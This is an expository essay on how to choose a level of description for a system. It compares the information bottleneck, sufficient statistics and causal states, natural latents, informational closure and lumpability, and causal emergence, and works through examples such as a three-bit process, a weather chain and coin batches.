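Straight lines cause more serious trouble if X determines Y. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the whole rising part of the curve is then straight. A latent's information about Y can't exceed its information about X or the entropy of Y. When X determines Y, a latent can always reach the lower of these two limits. The curve therefore climbs at 45 degrees until the latent has all the information about Y, and is flat from there on.

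Take the room with 32 equally likely temperatures and the window that somebody opens whenever it is hot. The corner of the curve is at 1 bit on each axis, and the hot-and-cold record sits there. For every latent,

β I(T;Y) − I(X;T) ≤ (β − 1) I(T;Y) ≤ (β − 1) H(Y),

and the hot-and-cold record reaches this limit for every β above 1. Raising β from 1.1 to 1,000 therefore gives no reason to change it. At β = 1 every point on the slope ties, and below 1 the best latent keeps nothing. We see the same thing in the three-bit example if we set all the flip probabilities to zero. All three bits then enter together at β = 1.

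This can be an advantage. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that the method robustly finds the corner, the most compressed latent that loses no information about Y. For the window, it gives a definite level without anyone having to choose β carefully. But that level is just Y itself, so the choice of Y completely determines it.

Compressing further than that need not group similar cases together. To store a quarter of a bit, we can report hot or cold a quarter of the time, at random, and leave the record blank otherwise. This latent is on the curve, so it is optimal. Likewise, with a thousand kinds of pictured object, a latent that names the exact object but is sometimes blank scores just as well as any sensible grouping, such as one that merges border collies with golden retrievers.

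This situation is common in machine learning because most training sets give each input a single label. To reach the points between the ends of the line, Kolchinsky and colleagues penalise the square of I(X;T) instead of I(X;T), so each additional bit adds more to the penalty than the last. They compared the two penalties on handwritten digits, using a network that had to pass its information through two noisy units. With the ordinary penalty, they found only an uncompressed solution, one with ten tight clusters and one with a single cluster. With the squared penalty, the number of clusters fell from ten to six to three to one as they increased the pressure to compress.

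The clusters weren't very meaningful. In one three-cluster solution, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs with the same penalty grouped the digits differently. The digits are about equally common, so any grouping with one cluster of eight digits and two of one digit scores about the same. Fixing the exchange rate therefore determined roughly how much detail to keep, but not which digits to separate.

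### Whether the optimal latents are nested

If the optimal latents for different exchange rates were always nested, choosing β would only mean choosing a resolution. This property is called successive refinement. It holds for two exchange rates if the finer latent can consist of the coarser one plus extra information, so that the coarser is a function of the finer. Equivalently, the coarser latent is a garbling (a noisier version) of the finer one.

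The three-bit example has this property. We can turn the best latent for β = 8 into the best latent for β = 2 by dropping the copy of b3, flipping the copy of b2 about 8% of the time, and flipping the copy of b1 about once in 8,000 times. The coarser latent therefore contains no information about the bits that the finer one lacks.

Gaussian variables have it too. Kline and Palmer prove that compressing optimally with an exchange rate β₁, and then compressing the result with β₂, is the same as compressing once with

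β₁β₂ / (β₁ + β₂ − 1).

For example, two rounds at β = 3 are equivalent to one round at β = 1.8. Kline and Palmer compare this to renormalisation in physics, which also coarsens a description in repeated steps. Charvin and colleagues show that successive refinement holds for any pair of exchange rates if X and Y each have two values, and that it holds whenever X determines Y. Their proof of the second result uses the uninteresting latents that are sometimes blank.

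They also found that a coarser optimal latent is not always a garbling of a finer one. They drew random joint distributions for X and Y, with three values each, and computed the best latents numerically. Each value of a latent gives probabilities for the three values of X, which we can plot as a point in a triangle. The coarser latent is a garbling of the finer one only if its points lie within the shape spanned by the finer one's points. If both latents have two values, each shape is a line segment. In most of the examples, the ends of the segment moved along curved paths as β rose, so later segments did not contain earlier ones. Once the latent had a third value, its shape became a triangle and could contain the earlier segments, but didn't always.

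The failures were small. Charvin and colleagues measured how much information about X was in the coarser latent but not in the finer one. At its worst, this was typically about 1% of what the two latents together contained, and it never exceeded 5.4% in any example. They noticed no increase as they tried larger sizes, up to 20 values for X and 10 for Y. However, they describe these as minimal experiments and don't claim that the results carry over to realistic systems.

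Hard partitions can fail by much more. Suppose that X has six equally likely states, and that the probability of Y = 1 rises through them in equal steps: 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75. Checking the possible partitions under Strouse and Schwab's objective gives these optima:

| β | Best partition |
|---|---|
| 15.2 to 44.3 | 123 \| 456 |
| 44.3 to 106 | 12 \| 34 \| 56 |

The three-block partition stores more information overall and more information about Y, but it isn't finer than the two-block partition, because it groups states 3 and 4, which the two-block partition separates. Moving from the two-block partition to the three-block one therefore loses a third of a bit, about 17% of the information the two contain together. So we can't get from one partition to the other just by adding or removing detail.

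Changing the target can remove even the small overlap that remains. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) considers an X made of two independent parts. If the target is one of the parts, an optimal latent contains nothing about the other, so the optimal latents for the two targets cannot refine each other, whatever the exchange rates.

The best latent can also change if we keep the target but score information about it differently. *Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck* (2026) keeps the limit on stored bits, but scores a latent by how quickly the error rate in guessing a binary Y falls as the number of readings grows. In one test, where some states were much stronger evidence about Y than others, the ordinary bottleneck's latent gave fewer errors only at error rates of about 20% or higher. To reach lower error rates, the alternative latent needed 18–25% fewer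 readings than the ordinary one.

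## The view that the probability distribution already fixes the level

Setting β in the information bottleneck means deciding how much information about Y to give up for a shorter description. If we keep everything that X reveals about Y and drop the rest, we don't have to set this trade-off, and the joint distribution of X and Y determines the level. This is the simplest argument that nobody has to choose a level. Natural latents, a more recent proposal, support a similar argument without treating either variable as the target.

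### Sufficient statistics

A statistic is a function of the data, and it is sufficient for Y if it carries as much information about Y as the data themselves. The full data are always sufficient. The minimal sufficient statistic is the coarsest partition of the data that is still sufficient. It puts two states x and x′ in the same block exactly when they give the same predictions, meaning that p(y|x) = p(y|x′) for every y.

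The partition that groups states by the distribution they give for Y keeps all the information about Y, because the states in a block all give the same distribution. It is also the coarsest partition that keeps all of it. Merging two states that give different distributions would lose some information about Y, so every block of any other sufficient statistic lies inside one of these blocks. Any two minimal sufficient statistics therefore determine each other, which makes them relabellings of each other.

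In the room with 32 temperatures, the minimal sufficient statistic for predicting the window is the hot-and-cold record. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and wants to predict the next 1,000 tosses. There are 2^1000 possible sequences, but only the number of heads matters, so the minimal sufficient statistic has 1,001 blocks.

James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi developed the version for processes that unfold in time. Here X is the whole past and Y is the whole future, and two pasts are in the same block if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. These blocks are called causal states. Crutchfield and Shalizi proved that they are the coarsest description that predicts as well as the full past, and are unique up to relabelling.

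For example, suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s, with the 1s always in pairs. Between pairs, it prints a 0 or starts a new pair with equal probability. To predict what it prints next, we only need to know whether it is halfway through a pair, so there are two causal states, however long the past is. The machine is halfway through a pair a third of the time, which gives the causal states an entropy of 0.92 bits. We can also keep track of the causal state without storing the past, because the current state and the next symbol determine the next state.

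In the three-bit example, no two states of X give the same predictions about Y, because each bit of X changes the odds for the matching bit of Y. The minimal sufficient statistic therefore keeps all eight states. If we read the example as a repeating process, it has eight causal states for the same reason.

Even the third bit stays in, for all that it adds so little about Y. It would stay in if it flipped with probability 0.4999, when it would carry about 0.00000003 bits. At exactly 0.5 it becomes worthless, and the statistic drops to four blocks. So the rule gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on differences that nobody could measure. Real systems are full of such differences, so in practice a strict demand for sufficiency tends to return the finest level or something close to it. (Estimating causal states from a finite recording raises its own question of which differences to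 believe.)

### Mediation and redundancy

Natural latents avoid this problem by adding a second condition that favours coarser descriptions. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X and Y but may use different latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both latents mediate between X and Y, meaning that X and Y are independent given either latent, as in the local independence that Bollen described. A latent is redundant if we can work it out from X alone and from Y alone. Their example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which any small patch of the bike reveals. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close, since separate chunks of the gas have the same temperature and are roughly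 independent once we know it.

Their main theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Anything that X and Y have in common has to go through the mediator, and a redundant latent is something that X and Y have in common. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* shows that the theorem also has a short proof from standard properties of entropy. Let M be any latent and R another. Then

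```
H(R|M) ≤ I(R;X|M) + H(R|X)
       ≤ I(X;Y|M) + H(R|Y) + H(R|X)
```

If M is a mediator, then I(X;Y|M) is zero. If R is redundant, then H(R|X) and H(R|Y) are zero. When both hold, the right-hand side is zero, so M leaves no uncertainty about R.

Suppose that a latent N is natural. Because N is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the coarsest mediator. Because N is also a mediator, it determines every redundant latent, so it is the finest redundant latent. Any two natural latents therefore determine each other, which makes them relabellings of each other. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* extends this result by showing that latents that meet the conditions with small errors are approximately unique.

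This would settle the question of resolution. If we coarsen N, it no longer explains everything that X and Y share, and if we refine it, we can no longer read it off from each of them alone. We therefore don't have to choose how much of one property to give up for the other.

Alice also has no alternative if she wants a guarantee. X is a mediator, because once we know X, we can't learn anything more about it from Y. Y is a mediator for the same reason. Bob might use either one as his latent, so Alice's latent has to be a function of X and also a function of Y, which is the redundancy condition.

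A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") suggested an everyday example. The temperature of a room affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples, and once you know the temperature, neither tells you much about the other. The temperature in degrees is too fine to be redundant, because you can't work it out from a foggy mirror. The reply was that the natural latent would be roughly whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. Another reader pointed out that this works only if goose pimples appear over about the same range of temperatures as the fog.

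### When an exact natural latent exists

Exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if some function of X always equals some function of Y, and X and Y are independent given that shared value. For example, b1 would be an exact natural latent if it never flipped and somebody tossed b2 and b3 afresh between the two readings.

The finest exactly redundant latent is Shannon's common information, now usually called Gács–Körner common information after Péter Gács and János Körner, who studied it in 1973. It is zero in the three-bit example, so the only exactly redundant latent there is a constant. A constant leaves all 1.538 bits that X and Y share unexplained, so the example has no exact natural latent.

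The same is true of any two dependent variables if every value of one can occur with every value of the other, as we should expect from most noisy measurements. Wentworth and Lorell accept this and say that the interesting cases are usually approximate. Their theorems are designed to tolerate errors, so we should judge the proposal by what happens when we allow some.

### The three-bit example with errors allowed

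The mediation error of a latent T is I(X;Y|T), the information that X and Y still share once we know T. Its redundancy errors are H(T|X) and H(T|Y), the uncertainty about T that remains for someone who sees only X or only Y. If we compute T from X, then H(T|X) is zero, and the errors in bits are:

| Latent | Redundancy error | Mediation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.538 | 1.538 |
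| "b1" | 0.081 | 0.619 | 0.700 |
| "b1 and b2" | 0.581 | 0.119 | 0.700 |
| "all three" | 1.462 | 0 | 1.462 |

The two latents in the middle have the same total to three decimal places, although one has twice the entropy of the other. The first is easier to determine from Y, and the second explains more of what X and Y share.

The latents "b1" and "b1 and b2" tie because b2 flips with probability 0.11. Including a bit with flip probability p adds h(p) to the redundancy error, and leaving it out adds 1 − h(p) to the mediation error. At p = 0.11 both are half a bit. If b2 flipped less often, "b1 and b2" would have the lower total error, and if it flipped more often, "b1" would. The totals are close only when h(p) is near one half, so for most flip probabilities the total would favour one latent.

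But adding the two errors with equal weight is itself a choice. For a latent computed from X,

H(T|Y) + I(X;Y|T) = H(T) − 2 I(T;Y) + I(X;Y).

The last term doesn't depend on T, so minimising the total is the same as using Strouse and Schwab's deterministic bottleneck with β = 2. The threshold for b2 was 2.0, so b2 is on the borderline. Someone who gave mediation errors four times the weight of redundancy errors would be using β = 5 and would choose "b1 and b2". When the conditions hold only approximately, we therefore have to decide how much weight to give each error, which natural latents were supposed to make unnecessary.

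The approximate theorem doesn't determine which of the two latents to use. It limits how much uncertainty a near-mediator can leave about a nearly redundant latent to the near-mediator's mediation error plus the redundant latent's redundancy errors. With "b1" as the near-mediator and "b1 and b2" as the nearly redundant latent, the limit is 0.619 + 0.581 = 1.200 bits. The actual uncertainty is 1 bit, the full entropy of b2, so both latents are consistent with the theorem.

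### A coin of unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She tosses it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The coin's bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch almost always has the same median. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair.

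Wentworth and Lorell's general bound counts that error twice, so the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. (Tracking the two redundancy errors separately brings this down to 0.058, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.)

The theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias, but not the uncertainty about the bias given the median. Someone who knows only that most tosses came up heads can't tell whether the bias is 0.55 or 0.95. The theorem doesn't limit that uncertainty because the median is a poor mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than 1 of them.

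A finer record of the first batch explains more. Suppose we divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bands and record which band the share of heads falls in. With two bands this is the median. The approximate errors in bits are:

| Bands | Redundancy error | Mediation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
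| 32 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

With equal weights, 16 bands do best in this table, while 8 and 32 are about equally good despite being two bits apart. Each time the number of tosses per batch quadruples, the batches share about one more bit and the best number of bands roughly doubles, but the best total stays at about 1.3 bits, so the error becomes a smaller fraction of what the batches share.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* applies the general claim to a die. The die's bias is the smallest summary of what 1,000 rolls reveal about the next 1,000, and the largest piece of information that each batch supplies separately. But the post adds that the rolls determine the bias "to reasonable precision", and choosing a resolution means choosing how precisely to record the bias.

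The same difficulty came up when Wentworth and Lorell offered a prize for a proof about natural latents. One reader imagined 32 coins with evenly spaced biases, each labelled with five binary digits. Somebody picks a coin at random and tosses it 200 times, then another 200. The reader suggested keeping only the first digit of the label, which records whether the coin favours heads, and expected this to be almost as good a latent as the full label.

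The reply was that it wouldn't be. We can guess the first digit from either batch, so redundancy improves, but the first digit is a much worse mediator than the full label. Someone who knows only that the coin favours tails can still learn from the first batch how strongly it does. Each digit we drop improves redundancy but worsens mediation, so a proof along these lines would have to find a cutoff at which both are acceptable.

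Another reader pointed out that 200 tosses aren't enough to identify the coin. Neighbouring coins differ by about six heads per 200 tosses on average, while luck alone moves the count of a nearly fair coin by about seven. With a million tosses per batch, neighbouring coins would differ by over 30,000 heads and luck would move the count by about 500, so the full label would be almost an exact natural latent. The number of digits worth keeping therefore depends on how many tosses are in each batch.

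### From noisy latents to partitions

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker redundancy condition. A stochastic natural latent is a mediator that may contain noise of its own, provided that Y gives no further information about it once we know X, and X gives none once we know Y. A deterministic natural latent meets the stricter condition used so far. Stochastic natural latents are not unique even in the exact case, because we can attach random noise to an exact natural latent, like the random serial number on a thermometer reading, and the result still qualifies.

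This would matter less if every approximate stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one that was nearly as good, since we could then ignore the stochastic ones. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025 that such a deterministic latent always exists, but one step was wrong. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) credits Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood with finding the mistake.

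*Redux* (Lorell, August 2026) proves that there is a constant C such that, for any finite X and Y, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of any stochastic latent. Lorell spent about a month getting AI models to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Another researcher, who had independently written the same conjecture in Lean, confirmed that the proof also covers that version.

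The proof gives C = 1,771. Readers have since reported lowering it to 698 and then 96, and one reported that it can't be below 1.948. Lorell's experiments had suggested about 1.84.

The size of C matters because a latent that records nothing is always available, and its total error is I(X;Y), which is 1.538 bits in the three-bit example. With C = 1,771, the theorem is informative only if a stochastic latent has a total error below 0.0009 bits. The limit is 0.016 bits with C = 96, and will be roughly 0.77 bits if C turns out to be about 2. The theorem also guarantees only that a good deterministic latent exists, and there may be several at different levels, as with "b1" and "b1 and b2".

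One reader wanted a stronger result, in which the deterministic latent would match the stochastic one's mediation error and only the redundancy error could grow. A counterexample in the comments, which a reader had obtained from the AI model Claude Opus 5, rules this out. It uses a noisy latent that is sometimes blank, like the ones on the straight part of the bottleneck curve, and so can sit between two levels, which a partition cannot do. For b2 on its own, the latent reports the value one time in ten and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.45 bits and its redundancy error is 0.05 bits. Any partition that mediates at least as well has a redundancy error of at least 0.5 bits, ten times as much, and reporting b2 less often makes the ratio as large as we like.

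### How much room small errors leave

The defenders' best reply to these examples is that the errors in them are large. If we apply the approximate theorem in both directions to two latents T and T′ and add the results, we get

H(T′|T) + H(T|T′) ≤ total error of T + total error of T′.

If two latents each have a total error of 0.01 bits, they can differ by at most 0.02 bits. In the three-bit example the limit is 1.4 bits, which is large enough for two latents to disagree about b2. But if b1 and b2 each flipped with probability 0.001 and b3 with probability 0.499, "b1 and b2" would have a total error of 0.023 bits. Any latent that did as well would differ from it by less than 0.05 bits, which would rule out both "b1" and "all three".

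I think this reply is correct but incomplete. If some of a system's features persist almost perfectly and the rest vanish almost completely, natural latents determine a level, and no reasonable weighting of the errors will change it. Even when the exact level is debatable, the difference may not matter. The temperature of a gas with 10^20 molecules is determined to about ten significant figures, and people who disagree about the tenth can still agree about everything they would ever measure. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to be like this, and they take how easily people learn each other's words as evidence.

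The reply doesn't help with systems that have features of every intermediate reliability, and we need the joint distribution to know which kind of system we have. Small differences between distributions can also lead to very different latents. Suppose Alice thinks Y is an exact copy of a million-bit string X, with one chance in 2^50 that the two are unrelated. Bob thinks they are unrelated, with one chance in 2^50 that Y is a copy. X itself is a natural latent with a tiny error for Alice, while a latent that records nothing is a natural latent with a tiny error for Bob. Their latents differ by a million bits, although the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. Fifty bits is a lot of evidence, though, and a single observation would almost certainly show one of them to be wrong.

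There is also the question of what X and Y should be. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on how to divide the world into observed parts. One of their examples is a process in which some features last much longer than others, where the natural latent between two distant times is whatever survives the interval. If we read the three-bit example as a process, we can compare the state now with the state after different numbers of steps. The total errors in bits are:

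| Steps between the readings | Nothing | "b1" | "b1 and b2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.538 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.783 | 0.339 | 1.217 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.987 | 1.987 |

After five steps, b2 has mostly been scrambled and b1 mostly hasn't, so the tie disappears and "b1" is clearly the best of the three. After a hundred steps, b1 is almost completely scrambled too, and the best latent records nothing. The process and its probabilities are the same in every row. The rows differ only in the interval between readings, which somebody had to choose.

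## The view that a system's dynamics single out a short list of levels

In the three-bit example, the best natural latent changed with the interval between readings. We can avoid choosing an interval by asking which levels can be used to predict their own future without the details beneath them. There are usually several such levels, but far fewer than there are partitions.

Software is the standard example. When a program computes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, whatever the individual electrons in the transistors are doing. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask when a natural system has levels like this, whose rules hold regardless of the details underneath.

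### Informational closure and lumpability

Let X be a process in full detail and Z a level computed from it. Z is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full detailed past does:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

The right-hand side is never smaller than the left, because the past of X determines the past of Z. The difference between them is the information that the past of X provides beyond what the past of Z provides.

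Suppose that each day is sunny, cloudy or rainy, and that tomorrow's weather depends only on today's, with these probabilities:

| Today | Sunny tomorrow | Cloudy tomorrow | Rainy tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Cloudy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rainy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A record that distinguishes only "dry" from "wet" is closed. The probability of rain is 0.2 after either a sunny or a cloudy day, so knowing which kind of dry day it is doesn't improve a forecast of rain. A record of "sunny" and "not sunny" isn't closed, because tomorrow will be sunny with probability 0.3 if today is cloudy and 0.2 if it is rainy. Knowing whether a day that isn't sunny is cloudy or rainy would therefore improve the forecast. Of the five partitions of the three kinds of weather, only the exact weather, dry-or-wet and the trivial partition are closed.

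The general test is lumpability. A partition is strongly lumpable if all the states in a block have the same probability of moving to each block. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out that if two states in a block differ in this respect, no single set of coarse probabilities can be right for both. A coarse record may still work well on historical data as long as the mix of states inside each block stays the same, and then fail when the mix changes. Weak lumpability is the corresponding property that holds only for certain starting mixes.

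Strong lumpability over one step guarantees it over any number of steps, so a closed level stays closed however many steps apart we take readings. For example, the dry-or-wet record gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 that it will be dry two days after a dry day, and the full table gives the same. If we instead use "sunny" and "not sunny", averaging the cloudy and rainy rows, we get a probability of 0.375 that it will be sunny two days after a sunny day, while the correct figure is 0.38.

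### The lattice of closed levels

Rosas and colleagues connect closure to the causal states of the last section, which group pasts that give the same predictions. For a level Z, they group the system's detailed pasts by what they predict about Z's future, then group the pasts of Z alone in the same way. They call the level causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, which means that Z's own past captures every difference that matters for Z's future. They prove that causal closure is equivalent to informational closure.

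They also define computational closure, which holds if the causal states of Z are a coarse-graining of the causal states of X. We can then get the best model of Z by coarsening the best model of X, without starting again from the data. Every informationally closed level that we can compute from the current state is computationally closed. But a level can be computationally closed without being informationally closed, because its causal states can be a coarse-graining of those of X and still omit information that would help to predict the level.

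These results concern prediction, so the word "causal" needs care. Rosas and colleagues note that closure lets us predict the effect of an intervention only if X includes everything relevant. If an unobserved variable drives both a and c, a may predict c well until someone intervenes to set a.

The closed levels form a lattice. Rosas and colleagues describe it as a sublattice of the lattice of all partitions, which is slightly too strong, because two closed levels taken together need not be closed. Suppose somebody tosses coins A and C afresh at every step, and sets coin B to match A if the previous C was heads and to differ from A if it was tails. A and B are each pure noise on their own, so each is closed. But whether they will match next time depends on the current C, which A and B don't reveal, so the pair is not closed. The least closed level above A and B is therefore finer than the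 pair.

If pure noise counts as a closed level, closure alone can't make a level important. A constant is also closed, because there is nothing to predict. And if a system contains two exact copies of the same process, each copy is a separate closed level.

Rosas and colleagues accept this and prefer a different lattice, built from the strongly lumpable coarse-grainings of the system's causal states. A noisy coin has only one causal state, since its past doesn't help predict its future, so it has the same position in the lattice as the constant. Two copies of a process also share a position. The lattice therefore lists the distinct computations the system performs, from full detail at one end to a single state at the other. Rosas and colleagues propose it as a blueprint of how the system works and don't single out one level.

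### How symmetries generate closed levels

We can find some closed levels without testing every partition. In Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, the starting point is a dynamical symmetry, a rearrangement g of the states that leaves the transition probabilities unchanged:

p(gx′ | gx) = p(x′ | x).

Swapping sunny and cloudy is a dynamical symmetry of the weather table. If we put two states in the same block whenever a symmetry in a given group of such symmetries maps one to the other, the resulting level is closed. For any symmetry g in the group, the states x and gx have the same probability of moving into a given block, because g preserves transition probabilities and only shuffles the states within each block.

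Any subgroup of these symmetries is also a group of dynamical symmetries, so it gives a closed level too. Smaller subgroups give finer levels, or sometimes the same one. As we saw earlier, choosing a group of rearrangements amounts to choosing a level, and we can get any partition by choosing a suitable group. Rosas's condition allows only groups that preserve the dynamics, and most groups of rearrangements don't.

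Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary. If we change the rainy row of the table to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, sunny and cloudy are no longer interchangeable, since one follows rain more often than the other. But the dry-or-wet record is still closed, because both kinds of dry day lead to rain with probability 0.2.

Rosas's smallest example is a chain of six states with the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. The six symmetries are three rotations, including the identity, and three reflections. They form a group with six subgroups: the full group, the rotations, three that each contain one reflection and the identity, and the identity alone. Six states have 203 partitions, and the symmetries pick out at most six of them.

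A larger example is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which every neuron is connected to every other and the network tends to settle into one of its stored patterns. Rosas used a 20 by 20 grid of neurons and stored 24 patterns, the letters G, J and R in each of the eight orientations that rotating and reflecting a square can produce. The network has 2^400 possible states, but its next step depends only on 24 numbers that measure how closely the current state resembles each pattern, so those numbers are a closed level.

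The symmetries of the square have ten subgroups, which give further closed levels. If we treat all eight orientations as the same, we keep only the evidence for each letter, while if we treat just the rotations as the same, we also keep whether the letter is a mirror image. Rosas measured how well several of these levels predicted themselves 250 steps later, and they did substantially better than randomly chosen partitions with the same number of blocks.

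That comparison confirms that closure makes a practical difference, but random partitions are a weak baseline because most of them are useless. A harder test would have used sensible groupings that break the symmetry, such as whether more neurons are on in the top half of the grid than in the bottom half. The experiment also doesn't favour any of the symmetric levels over the others. Which level is useful depends on the task, such as the letter for reading a page of text or the orientation for loading paper into a printer.

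Tracking a closed level can take much less computation than tracking the full system. Rosas considers a gas whose molecules hop at random between two chambers, at most one per step, while an observer with noisy sensors tries to track them. With 40 molecules, updating the probabilities of all the arrangements once would take about two weeks on a computer that performs 10^18 operations a second. Because the molecules are interchangeable, the number in each chamber is a closed level. An observer who tracks only this number can update the probabilities of its possible values in a few femtoseconds on the same computer.

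Rosas calls the number of molecules the coarsest closed level of this system, but whether that number is odd or even is coarser and also closed, because it changes exactly when a molecule hops, and a hop has the same probability in every state. Nobody studying gases has much use for this level, so most of what makes a closed level interesting must be something other than closure.

### Closed levels of the three-bit process

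If we treat the three-bit example as a repeating process, the eight symmetries found earlier, which swap 0 and 1 for any combination of the bits, are dynamical symmetries. They have 16 subgroups, and each gives a different closed level. These levels are the 16 partitions that all eight symmetries leave unchanged. No other levels are closed here, because the bits and parities all fade at different rates.

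The dynamics reduce the 4,140 partitions to 16, which still include the candidates "b1", "b1 and b2" and "all three". They also include the parity of all three bits, although its current value gives only 0.07 bits of information about its next value. Using the lattice of causal states doesn't shorten the list. Every state of X leads to different predictions, so that lattice has the same 16 levels.

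If b3 flipped with probability exactly 0.5, it would be pure noise, so the system would have four causal states and the lattice would shrink to five levels. At a probability of 0.4999, the lattice would still have all 16 levels. Sufficient statistics are also sensitive to differences too small to measure.

Some partitions also narrowly fail to make the list. One has three blocks and records b1, but records b2 only if b1 is 0. It isn't closed, because when b1 is 1, knowing b2 would help to predict which block comes next if b1 flips back. But b1 rarely flips, so the leak is at most 0.0025 bits a step. With real data, a researcher would have to decide how large a leak to tolerate, and tolerating a larger leak would make the list longer.

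This partition also shows that we can miss closed levels if we merge blocks and stop at the first failure. It isn't closed, but it lies between "b1 and b2" and "b1", which both are. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* makes the general point that a coarse level can be closed even if a level on the way to it isn't.

### Effective information

Closure doesn't rank the levels on the list, so some researchers have tried to measure how much each one adds. Jansma and Hoel use causal emergence, a theory that Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced in 2013. They reject the view that every level is as good as any other, which makes it hard to explain why most partitions are useless. They also reject the view that only the finest level has any effects, since most of science would then be studying things that have none.

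Take a system with n states, set it to each state with equal probability, and let it run for one step. Let C be the state we set and E the state that follows. The effective information is their mutual information:

EI = H(E) − H(E|C).

It is high if each state has a predictable effect and different states have different effects. Two further quantities measure these separately:

```
determinism = 1 − H(E|C) / log₂ n
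degeneracy  = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n
```

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 1 if every state leads to the same successor, and 0 if all successors are equally common. Determinism minus degeneracy is EI / log₂ n, a normalised causal score between 0 and 1.

For a coarser level, we have to define what setting the system to a block means. The usual rule, which *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) writes out in full, is to choose a block uniformly at random and then choose a state within it uniformly at random. In the original version of the theory, we search for the partition with the most effective information. If that partition is coarser than the exact state, the system has causal emergence.

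Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, goes through one of Hoel's examples, a system with eight states. Each of the first seven leads to any of those seven with equal probability, and the eighth always leads to itself. The effective information is 0.54 bits, or 0.18 on the normalised scale. If we merge the first seven into one state, we have two states that each always lead to themselves, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. The coarse description is perfectly predictable because it leaves out the random moves among the seven. Hoel compares this to error correction, in which a code with several versions of each message still works over a noisy line.

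### The uniform intervention

Throwing away detail increases the information to 1 bit here only because the intervention changes. The rule now sets the system to the eighth state half the time instead of one time in eight. If we kept the same probabilities for the eight states, throwing away detail couldn't increase the information. The merged block would have a probability of 7/8, and the coarse description would carry 0.54 bits, as before.

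Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, trace the theory's problems to this imposed uniform distribution and the averaging it involves. One problem is that the theory can merge states that have quite different effects. The effect of setting the system to the merged block is then ambiguous, because it depends on which state in the block we choose. Total cholesterol, for example, combines components that have different effects on the heart. Weighting the components equally gives a definite answer, but patients don't have them in equal proportions.

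Eberhardt and Lee also object that coarsening a description and extending it over more steps don't commute. Coarsening first and then running the coarse model for two steps may give a different level from running the detailed model for two steps and then coarsening. The weather record of "sunny" and "not sunny" had a mild version of this problem, with 0.375 in one order and 0.38 in the other. Strongly lumpable levels don't have this problem, but maximising effective information doesn't require lumpability. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that the objective doesn't account for how far the chosen partition is from being closed. Later versions also require the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to an accuracy that someone has to choose.

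Hoel and Jansma defend the uniform distribution. To find out what a light switch does, they argue, we compare up with down and give each equal weight, regardless of how many arrangements of atoms realise each position. In a randomised trial, the experimenter likewise assigns treatments according to a plan rather than by how often people already take them. If we took the weights for a coarse level from the finest one, we would have to count the switch's atoms before we could study it.

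This is a good reason not to copy the weights from the finest level, but it doesn't single out equal weights. A trial can put two-thirds of its patients on the drug and still measure the drug's effect correctly. Changing that proportion does change the effective information, which measures how much information the assignment carries about the outcome.

### From one winning level to several

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revises the theory because the original depends on the uniform distribution and returns only one level, whereas a brain seems to work at the scales of both neurons and whole regions.

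Hoel also argues that effective information misses clear cases of emergence. Suppose eight states fall into two groups of four, and each state leads to any member of its own group with equal probability. Effective information is 1 bit for both the states and the groups, so there is no emergence under the original theory. The normalised score is 1/3 for the states and 1 for the groups. Hoel therefore uses the normalised score, or a similar one based on how sufficient and how necessary each cause is for its effect.

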